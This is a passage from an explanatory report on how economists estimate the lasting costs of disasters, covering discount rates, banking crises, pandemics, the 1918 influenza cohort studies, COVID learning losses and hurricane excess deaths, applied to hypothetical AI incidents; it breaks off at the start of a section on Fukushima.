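Rebuilding is the simplest way a region recovers from a loss. Destroyed equipment leaves a shortage that makes new equipment profitable, so firms buy it. The replacements are often better than the originals. But spending on repairs counts as output, so a region's measured output can rise after a disaster even though its people are poorer. While workers are repairing a port, they also aren't building something else.

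Milton Friedman proposed a model in which economies normally recover from shocks. He compared the economy to a string glued lightly to the underside of a board. A shock plucks the string downward, and it then returns to the board, so the basic model has no permanent loss. According to Cerra and colleagues, the main evidence for this model is that the strength of a recovery depends on the depth of the recession, while the depth of a recession doesn't depend on the length of the boom before it.

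Substitution is faster than rebuilding. Shippers can switch to another port within days, and customers can move to another bank. This reduces the national loss more than the regional loss. If firms elsewhere pick up $1.5 billion of the $2 billion a year that the region loses, the national loss is $0.5 billion a year. A study that compares the damaged region with its neighbours would overstate the national loss, partly because the neighbours have gained.

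Reform is the only one of these forces that can leave a society better off than before. Some models in the review have "cleansing" effects, in which weak firms close during a recession and idle workers and equipment move into research, so output later rises above its old path. Similarly, a hospital network that had put off replacing obsolete software for ten years might finally do so after an attack. The gain belongs in the estimate only if the network wouldn't have replaced the software soon anyway.

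Theory can't settle whether a particular shock will cause lasting losses. A decade after the 2008 crisis, output in advanced economies was still far below its earlier trend, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Friedman's model. But the size of such losses varies a great deal between events and depends partly on what governments do. Cerra and colleagues argue that if recessions cause lasting losses, central banks and governments should fight them harder. A half-life measured after a weak response may be too long for an event that gets a strong one.

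Most events cause several losses that fade at different speeds, and the slowest can make up most of the total even if it starts out small. Suppose $1.8 billion of the region's $2 billion yearly loss has a two-year half-life and the other $0.2 billion is permanent. After two years the region is losing $1.1 billion a year, compared with $1 billion if all of the loss were fading, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But at a 3% discount rate, the permanent part has a present value of $6.7 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for the rest. Much of the work of estimating lasting damage is looking for small, persistent losses like this one.

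### The rates governments use

On 28 October 2026 the UK government changed the discounting rules in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public projects. It cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. The University of York (2026) called this the first significant change to the manual's discounting in 25 years.

The new rate came from a review that the Treasury had commissioned. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, start from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation in welfare economics:

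r = δ + μg

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the extra weight people give to wellbeing because it comes sooner, and is set at 0.5%. Expected growth in consumption per person, g, is 1.5%. The term μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, and is set at 1.25. This makes δ + μg about 2.4%. Half a percentage point is subtracted for the chance of rare disasters, and the rate is set at 2% after comparison with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules. Adding one percentage point for the risk that a project's benefits shrink in bad times brings the rate to 3%.

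They recommend lower rates for the distant future, 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow by then. Beyond 125 years they would drop standard rates and analyse the effects on welfare directly. This schedule puts the permanent loss in the example at about $80 billion over the first 125 years, so the long-run adjustments matter less than the choice between 3% and 7%.

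Freeman and Groom also recommend a rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in serious trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Defences against a very large AI incident seem to fit this description. At a flat 1.5%, the permanent loss in the example would bring the total to $143 billion. The IFoA, a British professional body for actuaries, would apply the idea more widely. Its *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) lists flood defences and resilient infrastructure among the examples.

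American guidance is less settled. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations, advised them to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the second half of the next century. President Trump then ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bring back the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that critics doubt an order alone can lawfully do this. The OMB also publishes new discount rates every year, but its March 2026 memo excludes their use in regulatory analysis and in cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026).

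The 3% discount rate reflects how people trade consumption now against consumption later. The 7% rate reflects the return on private investment, on the reasoning that money a government spends could have earned that return in the private sector. The 7% rate is reasonable for deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, but it is a less natural way to measure the damage from an incident that has already happened, because the people who lost wages did not receive a fund earning 7% to compensate them.

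Official discount rates work poorly for very large losses. Most of the UK rate comes from the assumption that people will be richer in the future, so a lost pound will hurt them less. A catastrophe could make them poorer, and the usual rate would then shrink the loss when it should count for more. If an incident cut expected growth from 1.5% to 0.5%, the Ramsey rule would lower the discount rate by 1.25 points. Freeman and Groom accept much of this argument, so they propose a lower rate for social insurance and a separate analysis for projects that could change the growth rate itself.

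The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that favours limited regulation, objects to the whole approach. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, the group argues that a society has no time preference because it consists of individuals with different values, so any official rate is a policy choice. That seems right about pure time preference but much less so about expected growth, because a growth forecast can turn out to be wrong.

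### Giving future welfare equal weight

Many philosophers and some economists think that pure time preference should be zero, because a person's suffering matters just as much whenever it happens. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, uses Christopher Columbus to show the effect of a positive rate. If human lives lose value at 5% a year, his life is worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. Even at 3%, one life 500 years ago would outweigh 2.6 million now.

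The argument concerns welfare, and it changes monetary totals less than people often assume. Setting pure time preference to zero would lower the UK's 3% discount rate only to 2.5%, because the allowances for growth and risk would remain. The permanent loss in the example would then total $90 billion instead of $77 billion.

The argument is stronger for deaths and illness, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable when incomes rise. For that reason, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from before the autumn change, set a rate of 1.5% for effects on health. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate and instead let the money value of health grow by about 2% a year, which has nearly the same effect. Discounting makes little difference for deaths within a few years. At 1.5%, the 160 later deaths from the hospital attack would count as about 154.

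The main problem with a zero discount rate is that any permanent loss has an infinite total, as the bottom right cell of the table shows. Losing $2 a year forever would rank equal to losing $2 billion a year forever, and above any disaster from which people eventually recover. A zero rate could also justify almost unlimited sacrifice by people alive now. Defenders can reply that very few effects are permanent, since later events would have closed a port or replaced a court system anyway, and that the fade rate, d, should include that possibility. Including it keeps the total finite but makes it depend on how fast effects fade over centuries, which nobody can measure well.

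British guidance used to handle the dispute by requiring a second calculation, without pure time preference, for projects lasting over 50 years. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping this second calculation. For projects that affect several generations, they recommend that analysts publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately. This would also be a sensible way to report the damage from an AI incident, because readers could apply any discount rate they liked.

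### Civilisation's path

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, count losses furthest into the future. The philosopher Toby Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve from now until humanity ends. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, an ordinary disaster lowers part of the curve and people may later recover, while extinction removes all the value that would have come afterward.

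On this view, a catastrophe short of extinction matters mainly through its effect on the rest of the curve. It could make later extinction more likely, for instance by starting an arms race, or it could leave a bad political order that never ends. An AI incident that killed a million people but was followed by full recovery would then matter less than one that killed nobody but helped make a dictatorship permanent.

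Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a catastrophe doesn't count as "existential" if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. By those figures, roughly 98% of such wars would not be existential catastrophes, although Shulman and Thornley expect one between the United States and Russia to kill billions.

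Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermism is a poor basis for government policy. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Combined with other plausible claims, the premise would also lead governments to impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters wouldn't accept. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the much higher spending on catastrophe prevention that they want from governments.

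The more immediate objection for estimating damage, though, is that nobody knows how to predict an event's effect on civilisation's path, or often even whether the effect would be good or bad. A severe AI incident might discredit democratic governments, or it might lead them to build controls that prevent something worse. *Cultural persistence*, an EA Forum reference entry, notes that some customs and beliefs last for very long periods while others change quickly. An estimate that depends on an effect lasting for centuries therefore needs evidence that the effect is the lasting kind. For effects that people could in principle lock in, Freeman and Groom suggest a different method, called real options, which puts a value on keeping a choice open. For example, a government could use it to justify paying to keep an AI system's role in the courts reversible, without forecasting what the courts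 will look like in 2300.

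## Output, interest rates and schooling after financial crises and pandemics

The attack in the last example cost a region 1% of its yearly output. Past banking crises have cost whole countries several times that, and on average the loss persisted ten years later. After pandemics, interest rates fell for decades, while survivors' wages rose.

### Output after a banking crisis

The best-known estimates come from *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008), which used data on 190 countries to compare output after a crisis with the path it would otherwise have followed. On average, output was about 5% lower after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of the foreign currency it needs to pay for imports and debts. It was about 10% lower after a banking crisis and 15% lower when both occurred together.

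The counterfactual in this study comes from a regression that predicts a country's growth in a given year from its average growth, its growth in recent years, and whether a crisis began that year or shortly before. Running the equation forward with a crisis and again without one gives two paths for output, and the gap between them is the loss.

That gap closes only if the economy grows faster than usual for a while. A country that normally grows by 3% a year would need to grow by about 4.1% a year for ten years to make up a 10% loss. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) used data from 1974 to 2012 and found that growth usually returns to its old rate without a period of faster growth. Civil wars were an exception in the 2008 study, because output partly rebounded after them.

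A permanent 10% loss of output, discounted at 3% a year, would have a present value of more than three years of the country's output. The estimated damage therefore depends heavily on whether the method can distinguish a permanent loss from a slow recovery.

Critics argued that a model treating all shocks to a country's output alike will show lasting effects from banking crises even if there are none, because most shocks last a long time. Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, illustrated this with an invented economy in which the effect of a crisis disappears completely within a year. The standard method would estimate that only a little over a third of the effect fades each year.

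Their own method estimates the loss separately for each number of years after a crisis, so it doesn't assume that crises fade at the same rate as other shocks. They applied it to 99 countries and 89 banking crises between 1974 and 2001, and still found a loss of up to 10% after five years, with little sign of recovery afterwards. This is fairly strong support for the original result, because they had thought the original method was unsound. But the loss was 14% in Africa and 6% elsewhere, so the world average was a poor guide to any particular country.

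Another criticism is that banking crises often coincide with ordinary recessions. The estimated effect of the crisis then includes output that the country would have lost, and regained, anyway. Controlling for the ordinary recession with other countries' business cycles reduces the estimated permanent loss from banking crises in industrialised countries from 6% to 4%. The same correction makes no difference for currency and debt crises. Even the 4% loss is permanent partly by assumption, because the data are too limited to estimate both a temporary and a permanent effect of the crisis.

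### Were these economies already in trouble?

In Teulings and Zubanov's data, poorer countries had more banking crises (the correlation between income and the frequency of crises was −0.35). Comparing each country with its own past removes fixed differences of this kind, but it doesn't correct for an economy that was already getting worse. Investors who foresee years of slow growth may withdraw their money and cause banks to fail. The estimated damage from the crisis would then include slow growth that was coming anyway.

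Cerra and Saxena (2008) report that their results for financial crises hold up under different assumptions about whether expected slumps cause crises. They also found that growth forecasts before financial crises were too optimistic, which suggests that the slumps were not widely expected, though some investors may have seen what forecasters missed. Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects in Times of Crises* that the 2008 study could not rule out that expected slumps caused the crises.

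Recessions that central banks cause on purpose, by raising interest rates to bring down inflation, provide better evidence because a gloomy outlook for growth is less likely to explain what follows. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, whose work the 2025 study summarises, found that output remained lower after about two-thirds of these recessions. Temporary shocks therefore probably do cause some lasting losses, but this doesn't show that a banking crisis causes the whole 10% loss that follows it.

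Separating the losses caused by a crisis from those caused by earlier weakness matters for AI incidents because an attacker can hit a healthy economy. If earlier weakness explains some of the historical loss, the same disruption to healthy banks should cause smaller losses.

Estimates of the lasting damage from the 2008 financial crisis depend on the choice of counterfactual. According to the hysteresis review by Cerra and colleagues, Ball compared later estimates of what 23 economies could produce at normal capacity with the path forecasters had expected in 2007, and found an average shortfall of 8.4%. Fernald and colleagues objected that American productivity growth had already slowed before the crisis, in which case the 2007 path was too high and the crisis didn't cause all of the shortfall. Cerra and colleagues concede that evidence from one country and one crisis can't settle this, but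 they think a productivity slowdown alone doesn't fit what happened in many other rich countries.

Recoveries are also easy to overstate when they are measured against pre-crisis income. Reinhart and Rogoff, whom the review covers, studied 100 banking crises and found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its pre-crisis level, with a median of six and a half. If income would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, a country that regains its old level after eight years is still 11% below the path it would have followed.

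The United States seems unusual in how strongly its output recovers after recessions. Some studies of American data found a strong rebound and little permanent damage, but when researchers applied the same approach to other countries, the rebound was very small. Much of the early research used only American data, which probably made recessions in general look more temporary than they are.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an effect that fades very slowly as permanent. In 1986 Blanchard and Summers offered a plausible theory of why Europe's high unemployment after the crises of the 1970s might be close to permanent. Unemployment stayed high for more than a decade, but it later fell a long way.

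### Investment and research as channels

In a 2025 study, Cerra and colleagues try to explain why output stays low. They use the same kind of regression as the 2008 work, with data from up to 193 countries between 1960 and 2019. A banking crisis lowers output by 7.5% on average, and most of the effect appears after the first three years. Credit to the private sector falls by 23%, investment by 20% and spending on research and development by 10%. Productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, falls by 5%. None of these recovers within the ten years the estimates cover.

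Investment makes up about a fifth of output, so a 20% fall in investment directly accounts for about 4 of the 7.5 percentage points. It may also lower output more gradually, because new machines usually contain newer technology and a firm that can't borrow to replace its equipment keeps using the old methods.

To test this, the researchers compared countries after 2008. A country whose investment fell 1% further below trend during the crisis had productivity about 0.4% lower in 2015–2017, and the fall in investment accounts for about half of the lasting productivity loss. This result held when they allowed for uncertainty and for cuts to growth forecasts, which could have lowered both investment and productivity. The result for research spending was less reliable, because it was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for the cuts to growth forecasts. Research spending also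 showed no clear lasting fall after currency crises, debt crises or large recessions without a banking crisis.

The comparison has a weakness common to most studies of 2008, because the researchers drew each country's trend through 2000–2008, which were good years in much of the world. By 2015–2017, output was below that trend in 90% of the countries that had suffered a banking crisis, but also in 65% of those that hadn't. The crisis may have spread to the second group through trade, or the trend may have been too steep. A simple comparison with the old trend would count the shortfall as damage in either case.

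The study also finds a bigger loss in advanced economies (12%) than in emerging ones (7%). Teulings and Zubanov found the heaviest losses in Africa and some former communist countries, but their data ended in 2001. The 2008 crisis hit housing in rich countries especially hard. Because a ranking of countries by vulnerability can reverse within 15 years, it isn't much use for predicting where an AI incident would do the most lasting harm.

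The investment channel would probably carry over to an AI-caused financial shock if the shock stopped banks from lending for a long time. A firm that can't get a loan puts off buying machines whether its bank failed because of bad mortgages or because an attacker corrupted its records. If lenders all relied on similar AI models and those models approved millions of loans that people couldn't repay, the result would look much like an ordinary banking crisis, and a lasting loss of 4% to 10% would be a reasonable starting point.

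Applying the 10% figure to an attack that froze payments for a week would exaggerate the damage, probably by a lot, unless depositors panicked and caused a real banking crisis. Historically, the recessions that followed heavy borrowing were the deepest and had the slowest recoveries. A frozen payment system doesn't create bad debts on that scale, and the loans would still be sound when payments resumed.

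### Interest rates after pandemics

Records of what governments and cities paid to borrow go back to the 14th century, while output records for most countries cover at most a few pandemics. *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2021) uses interest rates from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain to study the aftermath of 19 pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people.

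They focused on the *natural rate of interest*, the inflation-adjusted return on safe assets at which saving matches investment and prices stay stable. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so they estimated it by smoothing out year-to-year swings in actual rates. Then, for each horizon up to 40 years, they compared the forecast for the natural rate when a pandemic had just ended with the forecast when none had. This comparison is more convincing than the one for banking crises, because a weak economy doesn't seem to make a pandemic more likely.

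Twenty years after a pandemic, the natural rate of interest was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. In the final version of the study, the rate is still about 1 point lower after 40 years, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the rate may or may not have recovered by then. *The Long Economic Hangover of Pandemics* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2020), an article for a general audience, is the source of the statement, often repeated in accounts of the study, that the rate takes another 20 years to recover.

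The sample also grew, from 12 pandemics in the first working paper by Jorda and colleagues to 15 in the general article and later to 19. The main finding barely changed between the samples of 15 and 19. It also holds without the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, which is reassuring because both coincided with wars and economic distress.

In a December 2020 draft, Jordà and colleagues separate the effects of pandemics from those of wars, using data since 1495. The table gives their estimates, with interest rates in percentage points. The wage estimates are for Britain and adjusted for inflation, and the estimates of output per person are for England.

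| Years later | Interest rate after pandemics | Interest rate after wars | Wages after pandemics | Output per person after pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +3.1% | +1.6% |
| 20 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +7.2% | +5.1% |
| 30 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +7.7% | +4.3% |
| 40 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +8.3% | +8.0% |

Of the figures for year 40, only the one for output per person is statistically distinguishable from zero.

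The usual explanation is that a pandemic kills workers but leaves fields, buildings and machines intact. Labour becomes scarce relative to land and equipment, so wages rise and an extra plough or loom earns less. In the extreme case, the Black Death cut England's labour supply by 25% to 40%, real wages roughly doubled, and the return on land fell from about 8% to 5%. Survivors may also have saved more, out of fear or to rebuild their wealth, which would push interest rates down further. Wars destroy buildings and equipment as well as people, which would explain why rates rise after them.

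A lower interest rate isn't a harm in itself. Savers lose income and borrowers gain it, and governments find their debts easier to carry. It may be a symptom of harm, such as a shortage of things worth investing in, but it would be a mistake to put "1.5 points for 20 years" into a damage total as if it were lost output. (It could affect the total in another way, since lower market rates are an argument for a lower discount rate.)

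The rise in output per person isn't much of a benefit either. If a pandemic kills a tenth of the population and output per person rises by 5%, total output still falls by 5.5%. Measuring only the survivors' living standards could make it look as if the pandemic had done some good.

The study's main limitation for estimating severity is that it records only whether a pandemic occurred, not how many people it killed. Historians' death tolls are too uncertain to use, with estimates for some plagues differing by a factor of five or ten. The results therefore can't be used to determine whether a pandemic that kills twice as many people has twice the lasting effect, or to calculate a total-to-immediate ratio. Countries also differed widely from the average. Rates fell by 3 to 4 points in France, Italy and Spain, and by much less in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain.

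### Children of the 1918 influenza

Researchers can also look for lasting harm by following people who were exposed at a vulnerable age. *Is the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Over?* (Almond, 2005) used American censuses from 1960 to 1980 to study people who were in the womb when the influenza peaked in the autumn of 1918. As adults, they had less schooling, lower incomes and more physical disability than people born slightly earlier or later, and they died sooner. The effects were worse in states where the pandemic was more severe.

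The finding became influential. If it's right, measuring a pandemic by its death toll misses the harm to a generation of children who survived it and were poorer and sicker sixty years later.

The comparison works only if the babies born in 1919 came from the same sorts of families as those born in the years around them. Using the 1920 and 1930 censuses, Brown and Thomas found in *On the Long Term Effects of the 1918 U.S. Influenza Pandemic* that fathers of the 1919 babies were less likely to be able to read and worked in lower-paid occupations. Their children would probably have done worse in life even without the pandemic.

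In *Fetal Shock or Selection*, another team, Beach, Ferrie and Saavedra, tried to improve the comparison by using differences in how severely influenza hit each city, which were less related to parents' background. At first they still found effects after allowing for family background. The two teams later combined their results in one paper at a journal editor's request.

Beach, Brown and colleagues (2022) found little support for the original claim. The disadvantage of the 1919 group shrank when they accounted for family background, and it was small and statistically insignificant when they compared children within the same household. They also repeated the comparison between states and found no evidence in census data that influenza exposure lowered adult status. A comparison of schooling among Second World War recruits from 287 cities gave mixed results, so only that part of the claim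 remains open.

Census data from 117 countries show no consistent long-term effect of the 1918 influenza on education, work or disability either. Exposure in the womb may still do some damage, but an estimate for a future pandemic shouldn't include a large effect of this kind by default. The case is also a reason to be cautious about other studies of long-run effects. The original study had a large sample, a plausible mechanism and apparent confirmation from comparisons between states, but its main result mostly disappeared once researchers accounted for the parents' characteristics.

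### COVID-19: output and learning

It is too early to measure the lasting effect of COVID-19 on output the way Cerra and Saxena did for banking crises. Six years have passed since 2020, and their method needs about ten. Those six years also included other large shocks, such as the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and the steep rise in interest rates that followed. A gap between output today and the path forecasters expected in 2019 would reflect these shocks as well as the pandemic.

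Past crises don't give a clear prediction of the economic damage from COVID-19. Arthi and Parman (2021) observe in *Disease, downturns, and wellbeing* that no earlier event combines all of its main features. About 20% of the American labour force filed for unemployment benefits in March and April 2020, whereas unemployment during the 1957 influenza peaked at 7.4%. The government's response was also far larger, with a single relief law worth about 10% of a year's output. Predictions based on earlier pandemics would underestimate the economic damage, while those based on earlier depressions might overestimate it, because governments in the 1930s replaced much less of people's lost income.

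PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In September, the OECD (2026) reported its member countries' lowest average scores on record in reading and mathematics. Between 2015 and 2025, reading scores fell by 28 points, or about one and a half years of learning, and mathematics scores fell by 22 points, or just over one year.

OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading scores fell by another 14 points and mathematics scores by another 9, while science scores stayed level. Many people had hoped that scores would rebound after the poor results of 2022, the first round after schools closed. Pupils who took the test in 2025 were about ten years old at the time of the closures.

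Not all of this is a lasting effect of COVID-19. Reading scores peaked around 2012, and Reuters (2023) reported the OECD's view that school closures were only partly to blame for the 2022 results. About half of the fall in reading since 2015 happened after 2022, when schools were open again. The pandemic could still have caused some of that later fall, because the students tested after 2022 were about ten when schools closed, while the 2022 group was thirteen. Missing school at ten may do more harm to reading, although science scores should probably then have fallen too.

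Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and by only 4 among disadvantaged ones. School closures also explain this pattern poorly, since one would expect them to do most harm to poorer children, who had less space, equipment and help at home. Something else seems to be lowering scores, and phones and other digital distractions are plausible causes.

American results are a little easier to interpret. K-12 Dive reports that mathematics scores fell by 13 points between 2018 and 2022 and then stayed about level, which is roughly what we would expect if the school closures had a lasting effect. Reading scores fell by 14 points after 2022, which is much harder to attribute to the closures because they had ended by then.

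Even a modest learning loss would lower earnings for decades. Children who were between 6 and 17 in 2020 will make up about a quarter of the workforce from the late 2030s to the late 2060s. If school closures lowered their earnings by 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration, total earnings would be about 0.8% lower for those thirty years. This is much smaller than the loss from a typical banking crisis, and nobody could detect it in the national accounts.

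### From past pandemics to an AI-caused one

If someone used an AI system to make a pathogen, which of these results applied would depend largely on the ages of the people it killed. Wages rise and interest rates fall when a large share of the workforce dies. Jordà and colleagues expected a smaller effect from COVID-19 because it killed mainly older people, most of whom had stopped working. They also pointed to its lower death toll relative to population, and to heavy government borrowing, which tends to raise interest rates. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of working-age adults would resemble the old plagues more closely than COVID-19 did.

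Even then, the wage effect may be specific to its period, because it was seen mostly in economies where employers had no substitute for a missing farm worker. If firms could replace many of the dead with software and robots, labour would be less scarce and the survivors' wages would rise less. The owners of the machines would get more of any gain.

School closures and mass unemployment depend on policy and on the disease. Public health in earlier centuries offered little beyond simple quarantine, so the older record has almost nothing comparable to the closures of 2020. A future government might keep schools open if the disease spared children, or close them for much longer if it didn't. The learning losses from COVID-19 are therefore a guide to the effects of a long closure, and an estimate should use them only with an assumption about how long schools would close.

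The number of deaths a disease causes is a poor guide to its other harms. Arthi and Parman point out that very lethal diseases change the size and structure of a population, while milder ones can leave many survivors in poor health. Their example is hookworm, a parasite that was common in the American South. It rarely kills, but it causes anaemia and exhaustion. After health campaigns got rid of it, schooling and incomes rose in the places where it had been most common. An engineered disease with similar effects could lower a region's income for a generation and still score very low on a scale based on deaths.

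## Deaths and costs that follow storms, reactor accidents and outages

Puerto Rico's government first attributed 64 deaths to Hurricane Maria, which struck the island in September 2017 and wrecked its power grid. It later raised the toll to 2,975, based on an estimate of *excess deaths* (deaths above the number expected had the event not happened) rather than a count of identified victims.

Researchers estimate excess deaths by subtracting the expected number of deaths from the actual number. Death registers usually give the actual number fairly accurately, so most of the disagreement is about the expected number.

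### Five counts of one hurricane

Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, used Puerto Rico's monthly deaths from 2010 to 2016 to predict deaths in each month of 2017. Deaths were far above the prediction in September and October, but the evidence of excess deaths in November and December was much weaker. They estimated 910 excess deaths in total, with a 95% interval of 440 to 1,390. They found little sign of similar spikes earlier in 2017, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

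The expected number of deaths also depends on how many people still live in a place, and many Puerto Ricans left after the storm. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 18,510 deaths in the six and a half months from mid-September 2017, 1,650 more than the 16,860 a year earlier. But their figures imply that the population had fallen by about 3%. Applying the earlier death rate to the smaller population gives about 16,330 expected deaths, which raises the excess to roughly 2,180.

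The same adjustment for people leaving changes how long the excess deaths seem to last. *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* (2019) puts the death rate at 27% above normal in October, 15% in November and 6% in December, but the December excess disappears without the adjustment.

A household survey led by Harvard researchers produced the highest well-known estimate, 4,645 deaths. Its interval, 798 to 8,498 according to the economics blog Econbrowser, includes most of the other estimates. A later review, which Cowan and colleagues cite, accounted for people leaving and estimated 3,000 to 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018.

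Dividing the lowest of these estimates by the original count of 64 gives a total-to-immediate ratio of 14, and dividing the highest gives 73. Both ratios are this high partly because Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying disaster-related deaths, so the 64 probably missed many immediate deaths as well as later ones.

After Hurricane Maria, some customers waited about 11 months for power. Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of dying from sepsis rose by 43%, from Alzheimer's disease by 23% and from kidney failure by 17%, while cancer deaths did not rise. This pattern is consistent with people losing access to dialysis, medicines and routine care. But none of these estimates separates the effects of the blackout from those of flooded homes and damaged clinics. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a grid for as long would not cause that physical damage, so Maria's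 toll probably overstates the deaths from a blackout alone.

### Attributing a death to a storm years earlier

The Maria studies cover only a few months. Young and Hsiang looked for effects up to 20 years after each storm in the contiguous United States. This raises a new difficulty, because other storms have usually hit the same state by then.

They assume that every storm raises the death rate along a curve of the same shape, and that stronger winds make the curve taller in proportion. Where two curves overlap, they add. In simplified form:

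Death rate in a state this month = normal rate for that state and month + sum over k of (βₖ × wind speed k months ago)

Each βₖ is the effect of a storm k months after landfall, for k up to 240. If storms hit a state in 1995 and 1999, its deaths in 2001 include the effects of the first storm in its sixth year and the second storm in its second year. Young and Hsiang can't separate the two effects using that state alone, but storms hit other states at different intervals. They find the single curve of βₖ that best fits all the states and storms at once, without determining which individuals died because of a storm.

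Excess deaths begin in the month a storm makes landfall, rise for almost six years and fall to zero after a little over 14 years. Less than 5% of them occur in the first six months. A storm adds about 13 deaths a month in an affected state, which is too few for anyone there to notice.

To check for false patterns, they shuffled the storms among states and dates in four different ways, 1,000 times each. On average, the shuffled storms had no estimated effect. They estimated that a curve like the real one would appear by chance about 1% of the time or less.

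The published range of 7,170 to 11,430 deaths per storm understates the uncertainty because it covers different versions of the model but leaves out sampling error. In the main version, the standard error is about a third of the estimate, so a 95% interval would run from roughly a third of the estimate to five-thirds of it.

Some of the implications are also hard to believe. Storms would account for 3.2% to 5.1% of all deaths in the contiguous United States, 13% of deaths in Florida and a quarter of infant deaths. Nearly all of those infants were conceived after the storm. Without storms, infant mortality in the affected states would be slightly lower than in the states that storms never reach. Young and Hsiang interpret this to mean that storms explain much of the gap between the two groups. That would leave very little of it to be explained by poverty and poor health care in the South,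 although the affected group includes some rich northeastern states. They write that they first suspected a calculation error.

The *Peer Review File* released by *Nature* contains several objections from referees. One referee pointed out that storms do not strike at random, since June in Texas is not like August in North Carolina. Young and Hsiang replied that they compare each month in each state only with the same month there in other years. The referee also asked them to repeat the analysis with county records, which go back to the 1980s. They answered that those records were too short to study such delayed effects, and tested instead whether states with more people on the coast responded differently. They found no difference, but a county-level analysis would have been a stronger check.

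Another referee worried that the model measures only wind, although water causes most deaths during hurricanes. Wind speed accounts for only 31% of the variation in rainfall between storms and states. Leaving out water could make the estimate too low, and so could the deaths of people who moved to another state after a storm.

Parks, Kontis and colleagues, in *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*, examined 179 storms between 1988 and 2019 and counted deaths only in the month of the storm and the month after. They found about 18,700 excess deaths in the counties and years with a clear rise, or roughly 100 per storm. Young and Hsiang's curve implies that about 1% of a storm's deaths, or 65 to 140, fall in those two months. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first leaves out places without a clear rise, but they suggest that the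 studies agree about the short run and that the main uncertainty is about deaths in the following 14 years.

Studies of single storms give mixed evidence about those later years. Keenan, Soroka and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impacts of hurricanes on mortality among Medicare beneficiaries*, followed older people who stayed in their neighbourhoods after Hurricane Sandy hit the New York area in 2012. Over five years, death rates were 9% higher in flooded areas than in similar nearby areas that stayed dry. The difference was 19% in Connecticut but only 1% in New Jersey, which had more than half of the flooded areas. The death counts begin after the storm, so some of the difference may have existed before it.

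The economists Deryugina and Molitor found that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 made older and disabled people who had lived in New Orleans about 2 percentage points more likely to be alive eight years later, mostly because many moved to healthier places. Kaestner (2021), in *Alive and Kicking*, disputes this, arguing that the storm killed frail people early, which lowered the death rate for a while afterwards, and that the estimates shrink by half or more with better controls for age. He did not find a lasting rise in deaths either.

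Together, these studies make it likely that some storms cause deaths for years afterward, but they don't confirm a ratio of 300 or more. Until someone repeats the analysis with other data, that ratio is better used as a high scenario than as a central estimate.

### Growth after cyclones

Hsiang had earlier found a similar delay in economic data. In a 2014 study of 6,700 cyclones around the world, he and Amir Jina estimated that storms slow a country's growth for 15 years. The yearly effect is small, but two decades after a storm stronger than 90% of the others, income per person is about 7% lower than it would have been without the storm.

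*The growth effects of tropical cyclones in the U.S* (2023) finds a shorter effect in American counties. A storm lowers growth in the year it hits and the next two years, with no significant effect after that. For a storm measuring 100 km/h on the study's wind scale, the losses add up to about 1 percentage point. The two results are partly compatible because, as after a banking crisis, a county can return to normal growth and still be about 1% poorer. The county analysis also considers storms no more than three years back, so it could not have detected a 15-year slowdown. In addition, a rich country can send aid to a damaged county, while a small island state may have to borrow.

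### Three kinds of death after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The authorities evacuated the surrounding area, and within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned more imported fuel instead, and household electricity prices rose by up to 38%.

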